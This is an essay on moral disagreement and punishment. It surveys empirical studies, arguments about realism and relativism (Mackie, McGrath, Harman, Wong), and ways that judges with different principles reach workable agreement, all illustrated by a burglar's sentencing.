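Philosophers often look for radical disagreement by comparing cultures. In the 1940s, the American philosopher Richard Brandt spent time with the Hopi of Arizona and described their morality in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children kept birds as toys, tied them by the legs and handled them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and the adults saw little wrong in it. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, and did not find one. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in their basic attitudes.

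Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), replied that an outsider can rarely be sure of this. Two people disagree about an act only if they understand it in the same way, and an outsider cannot establish that just by failing to find a factual belief on which they differ. She also denied that a culture has a single moral view that an informant could report. These are good reasons to distrust any single case, but the objection about cultures matters less than it may seem because, as Smyth observes, two individuals are enough for a moral disagreement.

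John Doris and Alexandra Plakias found a better-documented case in the work of the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on the American South. White Southerners are more likely than white Northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. Cohen and Nisbett traced this "culture of honor" to settlers from herding regions such as parts of Scotland, where a man with a reputation for retaliation was less likely to have his cattle stolen. In one experiment, they wrote to employers across the country in the name of a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight after the man boasted to a crowded bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West sent warmer replies than those in the North, but there was no such difference when the applicant had instead stolen cars.

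Doris and Plakias tentatively argue that ignorance of facts or other obvious distortions cannot reasonably explain this difference, so it might survive ideal conditions. A realist can reply that nobody has asked the employers to reflect. A southerner who learned that his sense of honour once protected cattle might decide that it no longer has a purpose, as Wiegman thinks people should decide about retributive anger. But northern attitudes have a history too, and a southerner could ask why only his attitudes should have to still be useful.

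An even more basic difference is how much it matters to people whether an act was accidental. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz, Crittenden and colleagues (2016) told people in ten societies about harmful or forbidden acts, such as taking someone else's bag, and varied whether the person acted on purpose. Eight of the societies were small groups of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and two were Western, one urban and one rural. Intentions affected judgements to very different degrees, and in some cases not at all. Robinson and Kurzban's core includes the principle that deliberate harm is worse than careless harm, so this finding limits how far their results apply outside large industrial societies.

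Differences over how much intentions matter may still fall short of radical disagreement. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people think it improper to speculate about what is in others' minds, Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) found that islanders judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. The order reversed when the researchers first led them to think about thoughts instead of actions. It is not obvious which judgement was better considered, because an islander could say that the experiment had encouraged a bad habit of speculating about others' minds.

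### Whether neuroscience softens retribution

Retributive views may also depend on a belief about human nature. If people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer because they believe human choices are not produced by ordinary causes, then accepting a naturalistic account of behaviour should make them less retributive.

Azim Shariff and colleagues tested this idea in four studies, reported in *Free Will and Punishment* (2014). People who believed less in free will held less retributive views, but were no less willing to punish for the sake of good results. In one experiment, some students read a passage in which the biologist Francis Crick dismisses free will, while others read something unrelated. They all then chose a prison sentence for a man who had beaten another man to death and would first receive a treatment almost certain to stop him from reoffending. The students who had read Crick chose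 about five years, and the rest chose about ten. Students who took a course in neuroscience also became less retributive.

Later research has mostly failed to show that weakening people's belief in free will changes how they punish. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2022) combined 145 experiments that tried to change people's belief in free will, 95 of them unpublished. The experiments reduced the belief a little, by 0.29 standard deviations. After correcting for small samples and publication bias, the researchers found little evidence that this affected anything else, including punishment. In an earlier study by Genschow and colleagues, 87 professional judges came to believe less in free will after reading a text against it, but recommended the same sentences as before.

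These results don't refute the idea that retribution rests on a mistake about free will. A short text that slightly weakens a belief for a few hours is a poor substitute for years of believing, as Einstein did, that nobody could have acted otherwise. But the results do make it doubtful that popular science will settle the dispute about desert. People who keep their retributive views also may not have overlooked anything, since they may be compatibilists.

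### What philosophers think

Moral philosophers know one another's arguments and have spent years on them, so some writers treat their disagreements as the best evidence of radical disagreement. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected answers from 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. No theory of right action had a majority, even after more than two thousand years of argument. Respondents could choose more than one theory, and 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology, which makes duties and rights basic, and 31 per cent consequentialism.

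The same philosophers agreed much more about some practical questions. Three quarters thought capital punishment impermissible and 18 per cent thought it permissible, while 82 per cent thought abortion permissible in the ordinary case the survey described. Boespflug (2025) also finds clear majorities among experts on several disputed issues. Most of the philosophers surveyed opposed capital punishment even though they disagreed about which moral theory is right. This is especially striking because Kant's deontology demands the execution of murderers and many consequentialists have defended it whenever it deters.

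Of those surveyed, 59 per cent were compatibilists about free will and 11 per cent thought that nobody has it. The scepticism behind the quarantine proposal is therefore a minority view even among people who know the arguments. But these figures don't show how many compatibilists think people can deserve to suffer, rather than only deserve blame.

Philosophers may share biases as well as knowledge. *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement* (Singh, 2020) cites research in which the order of hypothetical cases affected moral philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and evidence that philosophers look for reasons to support conclusions they already favour. Singh nevertheless thinks that their training makes them better at moral reasoning overall. Their shared opposition to the death penalty may come from good arguments or from the politics of university departments. Their disagreement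 about theories is similarly hard to interpret, since it could persist because each school of thought trains its own successors.

### What nobody has measured

Almost none of this research was designed to detect radical disagreement. The psychologists wanted to know what motivates punishment, and Robinson wanted to know what the public would accept from the criminal law. Giving everyone the same facts about a case removes one source of disagreement. But the participants had only minutes to answer, and nobody checked their beliefs about prison or asked them to reconcile their answers.

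In a more suitable study, researchers would record what participants believe about the effects of each sentence, ask how their verdicts would change if those beliefs proved false, and then give them time to think and good opponents to argue with. The participants would have to include people who hold each of the four principles, and not only university students. Even this study would show only what happened under fairly good conditions. Smyth argues that actual disagreement is no evidence of what ideal reasoners would think, because nobody can know what they would believe. That seems too strong, since if a dispute shrinks as people learn more, there is at least some reason to expect it to shrink further. But this evidence is weaker the further the imagined conditions are from any a researcher could create.

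Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a distortion, and according to the encyclopedia entry, probably no one has a settled list. In disagreements about punishment, emotion is the hardest case to classify. Greene and Singer treat the anger behind retributive judgements as interference, so on their view a desert judge who is angry at the burglar does not meet the conditions of the test. Other philosophers think emotions can help people notice what matters. On that view, a welfare judge who feels nothing when the owner describes the attack may be the one missing something.

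## Whether moral disagreement shows that relativism is true

A retributivist thinks that a burglar deserves three years in prison. A restorative reformer thinks that he deserves no hardship but owes the owner repair. Their disagreement is radical if it would persist even if both were fully informed, impartial and reasoning well. Nobody has established that any actual dispute about punishment is radical in this sense. The best-known philosophical arguments from disagreement are arguments for views other than moral relativism, although many people would conclude from a radical dispute that relativism is true and each side is right by its own standards.

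### Mackie's argument from relativity

The error theorist John Mackie presented what he called the argument from relativity in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, considers this name badly misleading, because Mackie was arguing that there are no moral facts, not defending relativism.

| Mackie's argument | Objection |
|---|---|
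| 1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society. | Some differences come from applying a shared principle to different circumstances, or with different factual beliefs. |
| 2. The best explanation is that moral codes reflect ways of life. It is less plausible that they express perceptions of objective values, most of them badly distorted. | Self-interest, prejudice and poor reasoning could easily distort people's perceptions this much. |
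| 3. If the best explanation of people's moral beliefs does not mention moral facts, there are none. | An explanation can leave moral facts out without ruling them out. |
| 4. So there are no moral facts. | |

Mackie did not spell out the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without something like it. In his own example, he thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Similarly, someone might suggest that people approve of prison because they grew up in countries full of prisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement, this sort of explanation is neutral on whether moral facts exist. People who grew up among prisons might approve of them whether or not burglars deserve prison.

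A child may believe that 7 × 8 is 56 only because her class chanted it every morning, but the belief is true. A defender of Mackie could reply that whoever wrote the chant had done the multiplication, so arithmetic is still part of the explanation for her belief. The question for ethics is then whether anyone in the history of a moral code was ever responding to a moral fact, and the variety of codes does not settle it.

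The ways-of-life explanation could still weaken some realists' argument that growing agreement, for example about slavery, is a sign that people are discovering moral truths. They lose this support if changes in how people live explain the agreement as well as the disagreement. Gilbert Harman argues that we should not posit facts that help to explain nothing we observe, and his argument applies to moral facts if ways of life also explain why people have moral beliefs at all. Disagreement is then only a small part of the case against realism.

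Enoch attacks the second premise, relying especially on the influence of self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger have argued that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. If they are right, most of us are behaving terribly, which gives us a strong motive to think they are wrong. Enoch adds that it would be surprising if the American South had condemned slavery and the North had defended it, since both would have been arguing against their own interests.

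Self-interest explains less of the disagreement over the burglar's punishment, because the retributivist and the reformer may have nothing to gain from his sentence. Householders who fear burglary have an interest in sending burglars to prison, and prisoners' families have an interest in keeping them out, but some households are in both groups. A realist could appeal to another distortion, such as anger or sympathy, but would then have to decide whether it had misled the retributivist or the reformer.

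Smyth thinks explanations like Enoch's are too easy to give. If powerful distortions affect everyone's moral beliefs, they affect the realist's too. A retributivist who attributes the reformer's view to misplaced sympathy needs some reason to think that something more reliable than misplaced anger produced his own. Smyth therefore thinks disagreement threatens moral knowledge more than it threatens moral facts.

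### Whether truth should bring agreement

An argument against moral facts that relies more directly on disagreement needs a premise about what people would believe if moral facts existed. The philosopher David Wiggins proposed one: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence."

| The argument from convergence | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. If there are moral facts, people can come to know them. | Some moral facts may be beyond human knowledge. |
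| 2. If people can come to know a fact, they will agree about it in favourable circumstances. | People may be able to know some moral facts and not others, and some people resist good arguments. |
| 3. Even in favourable circumstances, people disagree about many moral questions. | Few people have ever been in favourable circumstances, and philosophers, who probably come closest, agree about a good deal. |
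| 4. So no moral facts answer those questions. | |

Realists are usually reluctant to deny the first premise. Russ Shafer-Landau, a realist, calls a realism with inaccessible facts "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal". A retributivist who said there is a fact about what the burglar deserves, but nobody can know it, would have no grounds for sending him to prison.

The second premise is easier to resist. A realist can claim that people know some moral facts on which nearly everyone agrees, such as that the burglar wronged the owner and that courts should not frame innocent people. Whether desert alone is a reason to impose hardship is a much more general question, and a realist can consistently leave open whether anyone will ever answer it. This protects realism but does little for the retributivist, whose first principle may then be something people cannot know.

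Enoch's simpler objection is that people may be too stubborn, confused or attached to their interests to accept a moral truth even when given excellent reasons for it. The convergence premise requires that people cannot be this mistaken, and he sees no reason to believe that unless one has already rejected realism. But his explanation fits obvious fanatics better than it fits the retributivist and the reformer, who are assumed to be listening to each other.

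### Opponents who reason as well as you do

In a 2008 paper, Sarah McGrath, one of Clarke-Doane's critics, built on Sidgwick's condition about competent people who disagree to make an argument that does not depend on ideal conditions. For example, two intelligent, honest people may have read the same research and philosophy about capital punishment, yet one thinks the state may execute murderers and the other thinks it may not. Neither has more reason to suspect a flaw in the other's thinking than in her own. McGrath argued that in such a case neither knows that she is right.

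| McGrath's argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. You do not know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to suspect her of error than yourself. | Some philosophers think that a person with good evidence may stay confident even when an equally competent person disagrees. |
| 2. Your beliefs about hotly contested moral questions, such as capital punishment, are in this position. | You may have reason to think that your opponents are biased or misinformed. |
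| 3. So you do not know the answers to those questions. | |

The obvious way to reject the second premise is to find a moral expert, but McGrath thinks nobody can identify one, because we have no independent way to check a candidate's record. We can compare a weather forecast with the next day's weather, but to check whether a judge's sentences have been just, we would have to rely on the principles in dispute. Philosophers have studied these questions for a long time without agreeing, so their training doesn't prove expertise either.

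Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, points out that treating everyone's moral judgement as equal to your own is less humble than it sounds. If each person is equally likely to be right, you are probably wrong whenever a large majority disagrees with you, and you should become confident of the majority's answer. That majority may include people from the past. David Killoren has suggested that most people in history whose judgement was as good as ours probably found slavery acceptable. Most may also have accepted executing murderers, in which case an opponent of the death penalty would have to defer to a majority that included people who watched executions for entertainment.

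In *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, King (2011) argues that the second premise lacks support and is probably false. McGrath responded by granting that opponents of slavery had good reason to think themselves better placed to judge it than its defenders, since money from the slave trade had probably skewed the defenders' judgement, but she asked whether any present controversy is like this. Sherman tentatively proposes the disputes over same-sex marriage and women's equality. Capital punishment is a harder case because, although racial prejudice or a prosecutor's ambition may explain why some people support it, many supporters have neither, and its opponents may have biases of their own.

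McGrath's argument also applies only where opinion is fairly evenly divided, because she treats being an outlier as a reason not to count someone as an equal. If nobody can identify moral experts, philosophers' opinions count for no more than anyone else's, so most philosophers' opposition to capital punishment is not enough to exclude it from her argument. Very few people think that all punishment is wrong, so the rule about outliers would apparently let someone ignore these abolitionists without considering their arguments.

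Even if McGrath is right, there may be a fact about whether murderers deserve to die, and people may one day know it. Richard Feldman calls the result of such reasoning "a kind of contingent real-world skepticism", which concerns what people know now, while they disagree.

### Rival conclusions

None of these arguments supports relativism in particular. Mackie concluded that there are no moral facts, the argument from convergence has the same conclusion for disputed questions, and McGrath's conclusion is about knowledge. A relativist has to show that relativism makes better sense of the disagreement than other views do, and there are at least four to consider:

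- **Error theory.** The retributivist is wrong to say that the burglar deserves hardship, and the reformer is wrong to say that he owes repair, because nobody deserves or owes anything in the moral sense.
- **Expressivism.** This is the usual modern name for non-cognitivism. The two people have conflicting attitudes towards what the court might do, and they could go on having them forever without either making a factual mistake.
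- **Constructivism.** Moral truths depend on some way of reasoning, for instance on which principles people would choose under fair conditions. If the same reasoning applies to everyone and yields a verdict on the burglar, at least one of the two is wrong, even though moral truth is not mind-independent.
- **Partial indeterminacy.** Many moral questions have answers, but this one does not, because "deserves" is vague or because no common scale exists for weighing desert against repair. A realist can accept this.

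Indeterminacy is quite plausible for some questions about sentencing. If burglars deserve prison at all, there may be no fact about whether a particular burglar deserves 34 months or 36. It is much less plausible as an explanation of the disagreement between retributivists and reformers. Enoch observes that if a question has no determinate answer, someone who says yes and someone who says no are both mistaken, so a realist has to explain two errors instead of one. Careful people would also probably notice that the question had no determinate answer, and most of us would then expect them to stop arguing, as we would if they were disputing whether a middling pile of sand is a heap.

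Relativists often add the premise that the disagreement is faultless, meaning that neither side has made a mistake. This seems true of the retributivist and the reformer, since both are sensible and well informed. Enoch compares them to two careful people who do the same long calculation and get different results. Even if neither seems careless, we conclude that one of them made a mistake, because we already believe that a calculation has one correct result. A realist can likewise treat the disagreement about the burglar as evidence that someone has made a mistake.

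This reply is available only to people already inclined towards realism, and Enoch allows that apparently faultless disagreement counts somewhat against realism for anyone who starts out neutral. But such disagreement does not specifically support relativism, because expressivists can also accept that neither person has made a mistake. Sodoma (2023) describes a difficulty it raises for relativists. Meeting someone who disagrees seems to give us a reason to reconsider our own view, and people often assume that this is because disagreement is a sign of error. If the reformer is right by her standards and the retributivist is right by his, it is unclear why either should reconsider.

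### Harman on agreements

On the simplest forms of relativism, the retributivist and the reformer can both be right, but then they no longer disagree, as critics since Moore have objected. They are like two people in different cities talking on the telephone, one saying that it is raining and the other saying that it isn't.

Gilbert Harman, a relativist, gave a reason to think that some moral judgements depend on a moral code. He thought that when we say people ought to do something, we imply that they have reasons that could move them to do it. He also thought that people usually have such reasons because they have implicitly agreed with others about how to behave. On this view, an act can be right relative to one agreement and wrong relative to another.

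In a 1975 article, Harman imagined a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who learned as a child to respect the organisation's members and despise everyone else. Harman thought it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill his victim, because our moral reasons carry no weight with him. On Harman's view, we can only regard him as a criminal and an enemy, whom the police should hunt down.

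If the burglar had grown up in such an organisation, then on Harman's view the court could lock him up but could not tell him that he ought to have left the owner alone. Since punishment includes condemnation, his confinement would resemble quarantine more than punishment. The retributivist would find this hard to accept, because the desert principle applies to anyone who does wrong, and on Harman's account it is not clear that this man did. An ordinary burglar, by contrast, would probably be indignant if someone broke into his own home, which suggests that he is a party to the agreement he broke.

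Harman's account does not settle the dispute between the retributivist and the reformer. If they are parties to the same agreement, they disagree about what it implies, and at most one of them is right. The agreement may not cover what should happen after a burglary, in which case neither verdict follows from it. If they are parties to different agreements, both can speak truly, but then they are not contradicting each other.

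The authority of these agreements is also doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral relativism points out that weaker members of a society may have accepted its terms only because they had little choice. A poor man may have been prudent to accept property rules that rich people wrote, but this hardly shows that the rules bind him morally. And if all moral reasons came from agreements, people would need a prior agreement to have a moral reason to keep the agreements they made.

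Other relativists make moral truth relative to the code of a whole society, which creates a problem for reformers. If a country's code is retributive, a citizen who says that burglars deserve no hardship seems to be wrong by definition. A relativist can answer that moral truth depends on the code's fundamental standards, not on prevailing opinion. The reformer may then be pointing out what her neighbours' beliefs about repairing harm already imply. But if she rejects the fundamental standards, she is still wrong by definition. People also belong to several groups at once, so relativists need some way of deciding which group counts. The reformer's religion, for example, may put forgiveness first while her country's law puts retribution first.

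One objection to relativism is that it cannot recognise moral progress. A relativist can reply that a country that abolishes public torture has improved by its own standards if its citizens came to see what their values already required. But if they adopted new values, the relativist can say only that the old practice is wrong by the new standards and the new practice is wrong by the old ones.

### Wong on adequate moralities

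The pluralistic relativism that David Wong shares with Flanagan and Sarkissian is more restrictive, because it allows that several moralities can be adequate, but not all. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong argued that every adequate morality needs norms of reciprocity. He also thought its norms must be justifiable to the people who live under them without relying on falsehoods, and that its members should try to stay on decent terms with people whose moral views differ from theirs.

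These requirements rule out some penal systems. If judges gave longer sentences to members of one race because they believed them to be dangerous by nature, the system would depend on a falsehood, and Wong could condemn it in any society. But the requirements do not obviously rule out either the retributivist's principle or the reformer's. Reciprocity could mean answering harm with proportionate hardship, or requiring whoever caused the harm to make amends. Both principles allow people to live together, and a society could explain either one honestly to its offenders.

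Wong also describes moral ambivalence, the experience of seeing, in a serious moral disagreement, that the other side's view is reasonable and becoming less sure that one's own is uniquely right. A reformer may feel this after talking to a victim who wants the attacker to suffer and has thought carefully about why. Relativism is one explanation, but a realist who was unsure of the answer might feel much the same.

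If both moralities are adequate, the two verdicts can both be true, so Wong needs another account of the dispute. Some relativists, including Wong in his earlier work, have held that moral disagreement is a conflict between attitudes and need not involve conflicting beliefs. That would make the dispute genuine, but an expressivist would describe it the same way. The claim that both verdicts are true does not help explain why they conflict.

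Relative truth may still be useful for explaining how people make moral mistakes. A retributivist who gives the burglar three years, but gives one year to a man whose assault was a much worse crime, has made a mistake by the standards of his own morality, however sincerely he approves of both sentences. Wong can say that these judgements are false. Expressivists need another explanation of why sincerity is not enough, and many have tried to give one.

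Research on ordinary people's views gives relativists partial support. In a common kind of study, researchers describe two people who disagree about a moral statement and ask participants whether at most one of them can be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many say yes, but a significant number do not. Participants are more likely to say yes when the two people belong to the same culture, and when the statement is about robbery rather than abortion. People therefore tend to assume that someone is mistaken when a retributivist and a reformer from the same town argue about a burglary.

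### Truth that depends on who is judging

Philosophers such as Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane have developed a form of relativism, known as assessor relativism, that avoids the telephone problem. On this view, the retributivist accepts and the reformer rejects the same claim, but whether that claim is true depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it.

When one person says that liquorice is tasty and another says that it isn't, they seem to contradict each other, yet it would be strange to think that either was mistaken. An assessor relativist thinks that the claim is true as assessed by people who like liquorice and false as assessed by people who don't. Similarly, on this view, "the burglar deserves three years" is true as assessed by the retributivist and false as assessed by the reformer. Nobody can find both the claim and its denial true by a single set of standards.

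Assessor relativism preserves the contradiction between the retributivist and the reformer, but it makes it harder to say that their disagreement is faultless. By the retributivist's standards, the reformer's belief is false, and believing something false looks like a mistake. An assessor relativist can answer that she is at fault only if her belief is false by her own standards, which it isn't. But then the retributivist has to regard her as both wrong and blameless, and it is hard to see why he should try to change her mind rather than let the matter drop, as people usually do when they disagree about whether liquorice tastes good.

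The retributivist and the reformer keep arguing because the court will do only one thing to the burglar. If both speak truly by their own standards, the best account of their disagreement is that it concerns what should happen to him. Clarke-Doane's rival properties of desert led to the same practical question. Relativists can give this account, but so can expressivists and realists, so the fact that the two keep arguing is not evidence for relativism over its rivals.

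### Whether the arguments prove too much

Harman and Wong are relativists about morality but not about truth in general, and they accept that the natural sciences are objective. Some people think that relativism refutes itself, because "all truth is relative" would itself be only relatively true, but this objection does not apply to them.

The arguments from disagreement also seem to apply outside ethics, which is more troubling. Philosophers disagree as persistently about numbers, causes and free will as about justice. Shafer-Landau objects that if intractable disagreement were enough to show that a subject has no objective answers, "the whole of philosophy must be demoted". Yet even though philosophers disagree about free will, either some actions are both free and determined or none are. This matters to reformers who doubt that people deserve punishment on the grounds that nobody has free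 will. They cannot consistently argue that there is no fact about desert because experts disagree about it, and then rely on a fact about free will, on which experts also disagree.

Enoch extends the objection to metaethics. Philosophers disagree about realism and about the arguments from disagreement. If such disagreement shows that there is no fact of the matter, then there is no fact about whether these arguments succeed. He asks whether it is plausible that rejecting ideas about gender equality need not involve any failure of reasoning, but rejecting an antirealist's favourite argument must.

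A relativist could accept the result and say that relativism is true in some metaethical frameworks and not in others, but this gives a realist no reason to change frameworks. A more promising reply is that moral disagreement differs from other disagreement. Mackie thought that scientists disagree because they have too little evidence, while moral disagreement reflects people's ways of life. William Alston suggested that philosophers who argue over when a belief is "justified" may be talking past one another. It would be much harder to say this of judges arguing over a just sentence. Evolutionary explanations may also undermine beliefs about punishment without undermining beliefs about causation.

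These replies help some arguments more than others. Mackie's argument depends on how we explain moral beliefs, so he can distinguish ethics from another subject in which people disagree just as much but for different reasons. Someone who argues that there is no truth on any question where careful people disagree has no such defence, because careful people also disagree about that principle.

Sampson's *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* raises a related problem for arguments like McGrath's. They rely on conciliationism, the view that someone who finds that an equally competent person disagrees with her should suspend judgement or move a long way towards the other person's opinion. But many competent philosophers reject conciliationism, so by its own standard its supporters should suspend judgement about it. David Christensen, one of its leading defenders, concedes that nobody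 can now be confident of it, but points out that it may still be true.

Other conciliationists have tried to make an exception for their own view. Tomas Bogardus thinks its truth is obvious on reflection, so anyone who denies it is not an equal on this question. Sampson replies that even conciliationists disagree about whether it is obvious. If this argument were legitimate, a retributivist could also say that wrongdoers obviously deserve hardship, and that he need not worry about the reformer's opinion because she denies this.

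Sampson's objection shows that nobody can use conciliationism to establish that moral knowledge is impossible while conciliationism itself is so disputed. But it does not entirely restore the retributivist's confidence, because suspending judgement about conciliationism is different from rejecting it. Suppose he would be 90 per cent sure of his verdict if he ignored the reformer, and only 50 per cent sure if conciliationism is right. If he thinks conciliationism is as likely to be true as false, a rough average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70 per cent. He still has a view, but he should hold it less firmly than before he met her.

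### Relativism and tolerance

Many people are attracted to relativism because they think it would be arrogant and intolerant to tell another society that its punishments are unjust. They infer that there is no objective truth about whether those punishments are just. Enoch objects that this confuses reasons for acting with reasons for believing. It may be rude or unwise for a visitor to lecture her hosts about their prisons, which is a reason to keep quiet but not evidence that the prisons are just.

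The opposite inference, from relativism to tolerance, is no better. In *Morality* (1972), the English philosopher Bernard Williams criticised a popular argument that he thought might be the most absurd view in moral philosophy. It runs roughly like this:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. What is right for a society depends on what helps that society to function.
3. So it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

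The conclusion is a rule for how all societies should treat one another, but the first premise implies that there is no such rule. A society that believed in imposing its penal code on its neighbours would be doing right by its own standards. Williams also denied that the nature of morality could require people to accept whatever other societies do. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico were greedy and brutal, but human sacrifice horrified them, and he thought it absurd to dismiss their horror as merely parochial.

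The same confusion appears in arguments about punishment. Some abolitionists object to the concept of crime because it "imposes" values on people who may not share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal punishment associates this objection with Herman Bianchi. The entry notes that abolitionists are also very ready to say how a state ought to treat its citizens, and it refers them to Williams. When Bianchi called the idea of a right to punish indecent, he could hardly have meant that it was indecent only by Dutch standards, or that a legislature that disagreed was free to keep punishing.

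The complaint about imposing values also applies to the abolitionist's own proposals. A court that orders the burglar to compensate the owner imposes the repair principle on him, and he may not accept it. If the court instead lets him go because he rejects its values, it imposes a risk on the owner, who may not accept that either. Every response to the burglary subjects someone to a rule they might reject.

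Relativists seem to be somewhat more tolerant in practice, according to studies cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jesse Prinz thinks that relativism may make people more tolerant even though it does not give them a reason to be. There is also evidence that people's attitudes affect whether they accept relativism. In a 2019 study, David Rose and Shaun Nichols found that the desire to punish leads people to regard morality as objective. None of this shows whether relativism is true, but it may explain why abolitionists find it appealing.

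An abolitionist who wants a relativist defence of tolerance has to add a moral premise. In *Moral Relativity* (1984), Wong proposed that we should not interfere with other people's lives unless we could justify the interference to them if they were fully rational and informed. The court could probably justify compensation to the burglar, who would expect it himself if someone broke into his home. But it might be unable to justify three years of deserved hardship to him if he would reject the desert principle however long he reflected on it. The retributivist can reject Wong's premise and reply that a wrongdoer is not entitled to a sentence he would accept as justified.

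## How people with different principles can reach agreement by argument

A retributivist and a reformer who disagree about what burglars deserve may still sit on the same court or in the same legislature, where they need a sentence or a rule that both can act on. John Stuart Mill thought people agree more readily about intermediate principles than about first ones. His remark opens *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994), a set of lectures on how judges who disagree about basic values manage to decide cases together. Such an agreement is a workable consensus if it is stable enough to act on, even if the parties' reasons differ.

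### Kinds of agreement

What people want done depends partly on their values and partly on what they believe each option would cause. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, use this point to distinguish several meanings of "consensus". Full consensus is agreement on the values, the beliefs and the choice. Two judges would reach it if both accepted the welfare principle, expected supervision to keep the burglar out of trouble, and therefore chose supervised release.

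People can also agree on one element without the others. In a dispute over a road through an Australian rainforest, two groups put the environment first but took opposite sides, because one thought the road was damaging the forest and the other thought it would help, perhaps by attracting tourists who cared about the forest. The second group ended up on the same side as people who cared mainly about the local community.

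Rawls hoped that citizens with different religious and moral outlooks would endorse the same principles for their society's basic institutions, each for their own moral reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. The rule against knowingly punishing the innocent is a good candidate for such agreement. A retributivist accepts it because the innocent deserve no hardship, and a supporter of the repair principle accepts it because the innocent owe nobody any repair. A utilitarian like Hare accepts it because officials who broke it would do more harm than good.

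Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a temporary truce that suits each side but may collapse when one of them gains power. The utilitarians would be keeping such a truce if they accepted the rule only until they had the votes to repeal it. But even sincere agreement may be limited. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite Jeremy Waldron's point that people who reach religious toleration by different routes arrive at different versions of it, which diverge in hard cases. Agreement on the rule against punishing the innocent has the same weakness, since the utilitarian's reason for it weakens as the threatened riot gets worse, while the retributivist's does not.

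Rawls was mainly interested in people who agree on abstract principles but disagree about particulars. Sunstein is more interested in the reverse, which he calls an incompletely theorised agreement. The parties settle on an outcome and a modest reason for it without agreeing on the deeper theory. His example is the US Sentencing Commission, which wrote the federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s. Stephen Breyer, a member who later joined the Supreme Court, explained its choices in an article that the U.S. Sentencing Commission (1992) reprinted. Some experts wanted it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the commissioners disagreed with each other about the ranking. Others wanted it to aim at deterrence, but nobody had data linking small changes in a sentence to changes in crime. So the commissioners analysed 10,000 cases and based the guidelines mainly on average past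 sentences.

A retributivist could accept those averages as a rough record of what judges had thought offenders deserved. Someone who cared about deterrence could accept them as better than a guess. Sunstein warns, however, that agreement does not guarantee a good outcome, and the old sentences may have reflected ignorance, confusion or prejudice. If judges had been harsher with black defendants, an average would carry some of that harshness into the new rules.

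In a compromise, each side gives something up, and the result may be one that nobody thinks best. A court divided between three years in prison and none might settle on eighteen months. Breyer described a less obvious danger, that if commissioners had tried to rank crimes together, one who thought pollution especially serious would have won a heavier penalty for it and then let a colleague raise the penalty for another crime. Such trades would have made punishment harsher in every area, though no member wanted that overall.

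Mediators try to improve on the midpoint between two positions by asking what each side is worried about. Suppose the retributivist mainly wants the court to recognize how serious the burglary was, and the reformer mainly wants the burglar to make amends and stay in touch with his daughter. A public conviction followed by a year of demanding weekend work might satisfy both more than eighteen months in prison would.

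Sometimes people can agree only on what their dispute is about. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this meta-consensus, and their main example is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado. Its 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. Neither group changed its values, but after months of meetings they agreed that prevention had to suit communities with a range of moral perspectives. They accepted a package that included moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, though each group still objected to part of it.

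The judges in the burglar's case could similarly agree that what he deserves, the owner's fear, his daughter's loss and the neighbours' safety are all legitimate considerations, while still disagreeing about which matters most.

### A vote that goes in circles

Meta-consensus can also make voting less arbitrary. Suppose three judges rank the three responses to the burglary like this:

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
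|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Prison | Meeting | Supervised release |
| Repair | Meeting | Supervised release | Prison |
| Liberty | Supervised release | Prison | Meeting |

The liberty judge ranks the meeting last because she distrusts an agreement that the burglar makes under threat of prosecution, and because a prison sentence at least has a fixed end.

Two of the three judges prefer prison to the meeting, two prefer the meeting to supervised release, and two prefer supervised release to prison. No option beats both of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the court first chooses between prison and the meeting, prison wins and then loses to supervised release. If it first chooses between the meeting and supervised release, the meeting wins and then loses to prison.

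Now suppose the judges discuss the case and agree that the main issue is how much liberty to take away. Prison takes the most, the meeting with its supervised work takes less, and supervised release takes the least. The liberty judge, reassured that a court will check whatever the burglar agrees to, moves the meeting above prison. The meeting now beats each of the other options by two votes to one, so it wins whatever the order of voting. No judge has changed their first choice or principle. Each now has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they lie from it, a pattern voting theorists call single-peaked.

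But a shared scale may come from manipulation. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this happened when Australians debated whether to become a republic, because campaigners persuaded many people to judge the proposals by how elitist they were. After citizens deliberated, the main division was between republicans and monarchists. A campaign that taught voters to arrange all sentences from tough to soft might also produce orderly rankings, but it would leave no place for an owner who wants to meet the burglar and doesn't much care whether people call that tough or soft.

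### Criticism without proof

Of these kinds of agreement, only full consensus requires people to change their first principles. Argument can also challenge the principles themselves, although nobody can prove them, as Albert's trilemma implies.

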